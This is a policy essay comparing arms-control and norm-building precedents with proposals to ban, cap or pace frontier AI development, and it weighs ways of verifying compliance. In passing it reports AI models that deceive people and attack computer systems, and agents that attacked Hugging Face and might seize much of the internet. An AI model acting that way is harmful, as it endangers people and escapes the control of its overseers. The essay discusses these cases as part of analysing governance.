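States have twice negotiated a ban outside the CCW after consensus blocked one within it. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on land mines but would not prohibit them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Only states that wanted a ban had reason to join. The negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 and could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. They refused the exceptions the United States requested, including one for Korea. The treaty opened for signature in December 1997 and entered into force in March 1999.

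Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. In November 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiations, and Norway began a separate process three months later. States finished the text at the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, held in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008. The conference's *Final Document* (2008) contains its records.

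The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Members of the mine treaty have nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, compared with about a dozen today. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 9 in 2013. The mine treaty contributed to that fall, as did clearance work and the end of several wars.

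The bans also had some effect on countries that had not joined them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, said in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because of the political climate. But this effect weakens in a major war. Russia has used both mines and cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine has used cluster munitions too, and the United States supplied it with them in 2023 and agreed to send mines in 2024. By 2024, recorded casualties had risen to about 17 a day.

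Members have begun to leave both treaties. Lithuania left the cluster treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine treaty, which has no provision for suspension and bars withdrawal during a war.

The norm against mines survives the departure of five countries from a treaty with more than 160 members. The five gave the required six months' notice and defended their decisions in public, which governments seldom do for a rule they consider dead. But all five border Russia or its ally Belarus, which suggests that a ban without the main military powers is weakest in the countries those powers threaten. If Finland and Poland joined a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, they would have to give up weapons that Russia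 could keep. Both recently decided that they could no longer accept this for mines.

A blocked majority has one more option inside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted before the conference that Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, call a conference on a new protocol and invite all states. The 98 would be more than enough if they acted together. But the article requires such a conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which states adopted by consensus, so Russia could argue that it would still have a veto. A process outside the CCW, like those of Ottawa and Oslo, would avoid this argument.

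### The one-third threshold

Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb is that norms reach a tipping point once about a third of states accept them, which would be 43 of the CCW's parties. In September 2025, Brazil told the experts on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties. The November count was 98, or 77% of the parties if all 98 belong to the CCW. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign counts 130 supporters of a binding instrument and about a dozen opponents across the whole UN.

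These figures look like a cascade, since support rose quickly after it reached about a third. The comparison is loose, because the counts measure slightly different commitments and speaking in favour of negotiations is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon. France and Britain backed the mine ban near its tipping point, but on autonomous weapons Britain still resists binding rules, France wants a hybrid approach, and the United States has moved from voting for the Assembly's resolution to voting against it. Passing the threshold suggests that a separate treaty would attract many members quickly, but it gives little reason to expect the main producers to follow.

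### Eleven norms for cyber operations

Russia first brought information security to the General Assembly in 1998. The Assembly then set up a series of small expert groups, in which governments' representatives worked by consensus. The group that finished in July 2015 had 20 members, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime:

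1. Cooperate to make information technology more stable and secure.
2. Consider all the relevant information before blaming someone for an incident.
3. Do not knowingly let others use your territory for unlawful cyber acts.
4. Exchange information and help prosecute terrorists and criminals.
5. Respect human rights online, including privacy.
6. Do not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, contrary to international law.
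7. Protect your own critical infrastructure.
8. Respond to requests for help from a state under attack.
9. Protect the supply chain for technology products.
10. Report software flaws responsibly.
11. Do not attack other states' emergency response teams, or use your own to attack.

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling on all states to be guided by the group's report. Twenty governments had negotiated the report, and the other 173 accepted it unchanged. This was possible because the norms are not legally binding and the rivals most likely to object had written them together. The G20 and several regional organisations also endorsed the group's work.

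The next expert group collapsed in 2017 because its members disagreed over how the law of self-defence and humanitarian law apply to cyber operations. In 2018 the Assembly created two competing forums. It approved a Russian-sponsored working group open to every UN member by 119 votes to 46, and another small expert group, sponsored by the United States, by 138 to 12. Both finished in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms, so the split delayed the work but did not produce competing sets of norms.

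A second open-ended group ran until July 2025. It created a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about an incident, and it ended by agreeing on a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, to start work by March 2026. Every state now has a seat, which gives more states a stake in the norms, but the Mechanism also decides by consensus, so any state can block a new norm.

### Whether states keep the cyber norms

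On the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and later operations. The later operations included NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017 and disrupted shipping, drug manufacturing and hospitals in many countries. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

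Other governments face similar accusations. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in May 2017. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over an attack on its online public services. In 2024 the United States and its allies said hackers working for the Chinese state had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt those services in a crisis. All the accused governments deny responsibility.

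Some of this conduct may not break the norm on infrastructure, which forbids only operations that both violate international law and intentionally damage infrastructure. The makers of NotPetya may not have meant to stop a Danish shipping company's ports. Hackers who enter a water company's network and wait have not yet damaged anything. A government at war can claim that a power station is a lawful military target. States that disagreed about the law could all accept the norm because it did not settle those disagreements.

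Public attribution has become the main way governments enforce cyber norms. They now often publish technical evidence jointly, and the EU imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks in 2020. After the attack on Albania, the White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging infrastructure. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, such an accusation is evidence that the norm exists, at least for the accusers. Denials by accused governments are weaker evidence, because a government would want to hide its operation whether or not a norm forbade it.

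There is little sign that attribution has reduced attacks. The best evidence of restraint comes from a narrower promise. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. The security company FireEye later reported far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, although the decline had begun a year before the agreement and the United States had also threatened sanctions. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

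Russia's record on criminals who operate from its territory is similar. In January 2022 it arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States, in line with the third norm. Cooperation stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. In both cases, the government's restraint depended on what it wanted from the United States at the time.

### The two efforts compared

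| | Autonomous weapons talks | Mine treaty | Cyber norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block | Any of the 128 parties | No single state, because two thirds could adopt the text | Any of the 20 experts, then in practice any large state |
| How precise the rule is | General principles, with no agreed ban | A complete ban on one kind of weapon | Broad wording with legal exceptions |
| Whether others can see breaches | Rarely, because the human role depends on software and procedure | Often, because mines stay in the ground | Often the damage, but seldom who caused it without months of work |
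| What changed in behaviour | No clear change in how armed forces use autonomy | Destroyed stocks and fewer producers, mostly among members | More public accusations, with no clear fall in attacks |

The consensus rule only partly explains the difference, since the cyber experts also worked by consensus and reached agreement. They agreed because the text they wanted was voluntary. Russia and the United States blocked the weapons mandate because the majority wanted it to lead to law. A government that proposes an AI norm in a consensus forum should expect the same choice between a text that everyone accepts and one that restricts the states with the most to lose.

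Precision and visibility seem to matter more once a norm exists. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may attack without it after a software update, and its wreckage might not show which mode it was in. Frontier AI is more like the drone, because a developer can run an unreleased model on ordinary servers without anyone outside noticing.

Negotiators can make some breaches of an AI rule easier to see by choosing what the rule covers. A promise to "use AI responsibly" would be as hard to check as the cyber norm on infrastructure. Governments could much more easily check a rule requiring an outside laboratory to publish a test report before any model above a fixed compute threshold goes on sale, because they could all see when a report was missing. The rule would still not cover models that a company never sells.

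## Proposals to prohibit or slow dangerous AI development

Several proposals would take effect before or during training, so they would cover even models that a company never sells. Some draw red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that governments would prohibit whatever the benefits. Others would slow development, an approach their supporters call pacing.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

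More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, no such agreement appears close.

The call gives examples of bans and leaves the treaty text to governments. Its examples would keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and ban mass surveillance, social scoring, AI that poses as a human, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quotes two examples that concern frontier systems. One would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", and the other would prohibit systems that people can't immediately shut down after losing control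 of them. An independent body would oversee the bans.

These example rules would need much more detail before anyone could enforce them. Leading developers already use their models to help build the next ones. The ban on self-improvement would change almost nothing if a manager's approval of such a project counted as authorisation, but it would stop much of today's research if a person had to approve every change. The shutdown rule might ban open weights, since nobody can switch off copies on private computers.

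Other campaigners base their proposals on human rights. Global Partners' *Drawing the Line* (2026), published days before the UN dialogue in Geneva, calls for clear prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to those rights.

### How the AI Act words its prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already contains red lines of this kind, which have applied since February 2025. The 2024 text lists eight practices, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the maximum for breaking the Act's rules on frontier models.

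Article 5's ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments. It applies when a system evaluates people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is either "unjustified or disproportionate" or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A city that put a family at the bottom of its housing list because the father had unpaid library fines would probably break this rule, but a lender that refused him a loan because he had missed earlier loan payments probably wouldn't.

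Article 5 also prohibits AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality. The word "solely" raises the same problem here as in data protection law. Police can't act on software that marks a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and lack of a job. They can use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime, such as stolen goods in his car. Cases where an officer adds a weak fact to a strong prediction are harder to judge. The ban also doesn't generally cover forecasts about places, so police could still use one to send extra patrols to his street.

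A regulator can enforce the EU AI Act's bans even if the person affected never learns about the software. A worldwide ban on social scoring would have some support, because UNESCO's members rejected the practice in 2021. But each government would want to decide what counts as "disproportionate" treatment, and the AI Act exempts national security entirely.

### Draft treaties that cap training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of any AI system trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. States would also negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the treaty, test emergency plans and protect whistleblowers.

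Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans before it is safe to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². It would also restrict research that makes dangerous AI easier to build, and require clusters more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in monitored facilities. The researchers call their numbers guesses and point out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA.

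Leading models take about 10²⁷ operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so the cap is a thousand times lower. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train successors with that much computation.

The rule on small clusters is based on how long they would take to train a large model. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, while 16 would take almost five years.

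### Pacing plans

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI itself endorsed the aim, but said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

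The companies want outside help because a company that slows down alone falls behind, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and soon went further. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. Current models, by contrast, can deceive people and attack computer systems. He believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

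Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation on 30 November. It would apply to companies at or near the frontier and has five parts:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the model and can block its release or its training.
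3. Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
4. The company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. An agency blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026) observes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the second and fifth parts together come close to a licence to train. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research, but came to prefer capability levels because they reward a company for making its models safer. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

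Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which its staff can use a new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. The company also delayed training its next model from November to January at the earliest, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait for each new generation of models is hopelessly short. If there are six more generations once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, as Häggström assumes, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and 90-day waits about a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

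OpenAI published its own essay within hours. The company wants shared limits on capability that rise only as safeguards are shown to work, but Parekh notes that the essay specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could have very different capabilities.

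| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A listed use or behaviour | Governments prohibit it | An independent body that the parties set up | No end point |
| Miotti's treaty | Training compute above an agreed cap | Do not develop the system | States, then an international agency | A new agreement on the cap |
| Superintelligence agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or research towards superintelligence | Stop | A coalition led by the United States and China | Evidence that development can continue safely |
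| Pacing the Frontier | AI development that becomes too fast | Build the tools for a slowdown beforehand | Nobody yet | Left open |
| Amodei's outline | Training or internal use of a frontier model | Assess, test, wait and match capability with safeguards | A government agency | The wait expires, or the safeguards catch up |

### Checking whether anyone is cheating

Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. These rely on security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that physical inspections can often substitute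 for technology that isn't ready, if governments are willing to let inspectors in.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Purchases and shipments large enough for forbidden training | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has, how they connect, and signs of a large training run | Undeclared sites, and a dangerous purpose behind work that looks ordinary |
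| Power use | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and whether the chips train models or serve customers |
| Outside evaluators | Broken safety promises and internal use | Whatever the company withholds, and companies that admit no evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and deliberate cheating | Breaches that staff don't recognise or dare not report |

Monitoring power use works much better for high compute limits than for low ones. Training with 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a sizeable power station produces. Satellites and grid records would reveal such a site. The thousand chips that could reach the draft agreement's cap in a month would need only 1.4 megawatts, which could go unnoticed in an ordinary factory.

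Enforcing a low cap would therefore depend mainly on counting chips, and smugglers already evade existing export controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate, 140,000, would be enough for 140 such training runs at once. A tighter system could track new chips from the factory onwards, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones, but it would still have to find the chips already in use.

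Amodei calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step in verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR worked at Anthropic only with the company's consent.

Whistleblowers may be the only defence against a project that a government hides. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after joining it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

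### Cloning and genome editing

Nearly every government opposed cloning to produce a baby, but UN talks on a worldwide ban stalled over how much to ban. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty covering only that kind of cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, while Britain, Belgium and China wanted to keep that legal. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the talks.

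On 8 March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed 84 to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments that allowed research cloning could read that phrase as an exception, and Britain said the declaration would not change its policy.

The cloning treaty stalled because one side would not accept a ban that covered only reproductive cloning. Talks on AI would run the same risk if negotiators combined in one text a cap on training and a widely acceptable red line, such as human control of nuclear launches.

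The norm against heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on, had no worldwide treaty either. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support, and Chinese guidelines already forbade it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans and had not alerted the authorities.

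The breach seems to have strengthened the norm. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China added a ban to its criminal code that took effect in 2021. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) examined 96 countries with relevant policies and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. None explicitly permitted it. The organisers of a 2023 summit still considered the practice unacceptable.

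He Jiankui's own government punished him, and his experiment had little commercial or military value. An AI developer that crossed a red line might gain large commercial and military advantages, and its government might prefer to protect it. The genome editing norm may soon face a similar test, since American start-ups began raising money in 2025 for research on editing embryos.

### The case against binding limits

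David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks people exaggerate the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Limits are sure to have drawbacks, such as delaying medical discoveries, while the catastrophe they are meant to prevent may never come. Developers also benefit when people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful.

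AI developers say they can't yet control much stronger models. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". These warnings are hard to dismiss as advertising because the same companies have delayed their own training. Still, uncertainty about the risk is a better argument for limits that governments can loosen later, such as a waiting period, than for an indefinite ban.

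A second objection is that limits would help rivals who ignore them. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day wait could use up a quarter to half of that lead, though it would cost a company less than a full stop because the company could sell its new model in the meantime. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports. But China has little reason to accept limits on its developers from a country that is also cutting off its chip supply, so protecting the lead this way may make a joint agreement harder to reach.

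Sacks also objects that the rules would entrench large firms. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. According to EconoTimes, Sacks criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use, because it would reach smaller developers too. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, and one with $100 million would spend 10%.

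This objection is strong against a low compute threshold but weaker against Amodei's outline, which covers only companies at or near the frontier. Legislators can also add a revenue threshold, as California did. Anthropic could well profit from such a law, but that wouldn't show the law was unnecessary. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's plan had a "chilly reception" outside the company.

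Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. Lawsuits penalise harm without requiring anyone to predict it. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and would let states pass stricter laws than Congress. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but considers Anthropic's safety standards inadequate. Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

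### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Some of these disagreements are about facts that governments could establish within a year or two. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. Independent tests could show by September 2027 whether models are close to that ability and whether they still behave as badly.

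Outside evaluators could also test the value of extra time by comparing Anthropic's models and security before and after the delay to its next model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues. If little improved, a longer wait would be hard to defend. The objection that waiting gives up a competitive advantage would be somewhat weaker if rivals did not gain ground during the delay.

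A treaty's success depends on whether inspectors can find hidden training runs. A government could test this cheaply by having one team hide a thousand-chip run in the government's own data centres while another team tried to find it. If the inspectors usually failed, a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would mainly restrict countries that complied, and negotiators would do better to choose a higher limit that they could enforce.
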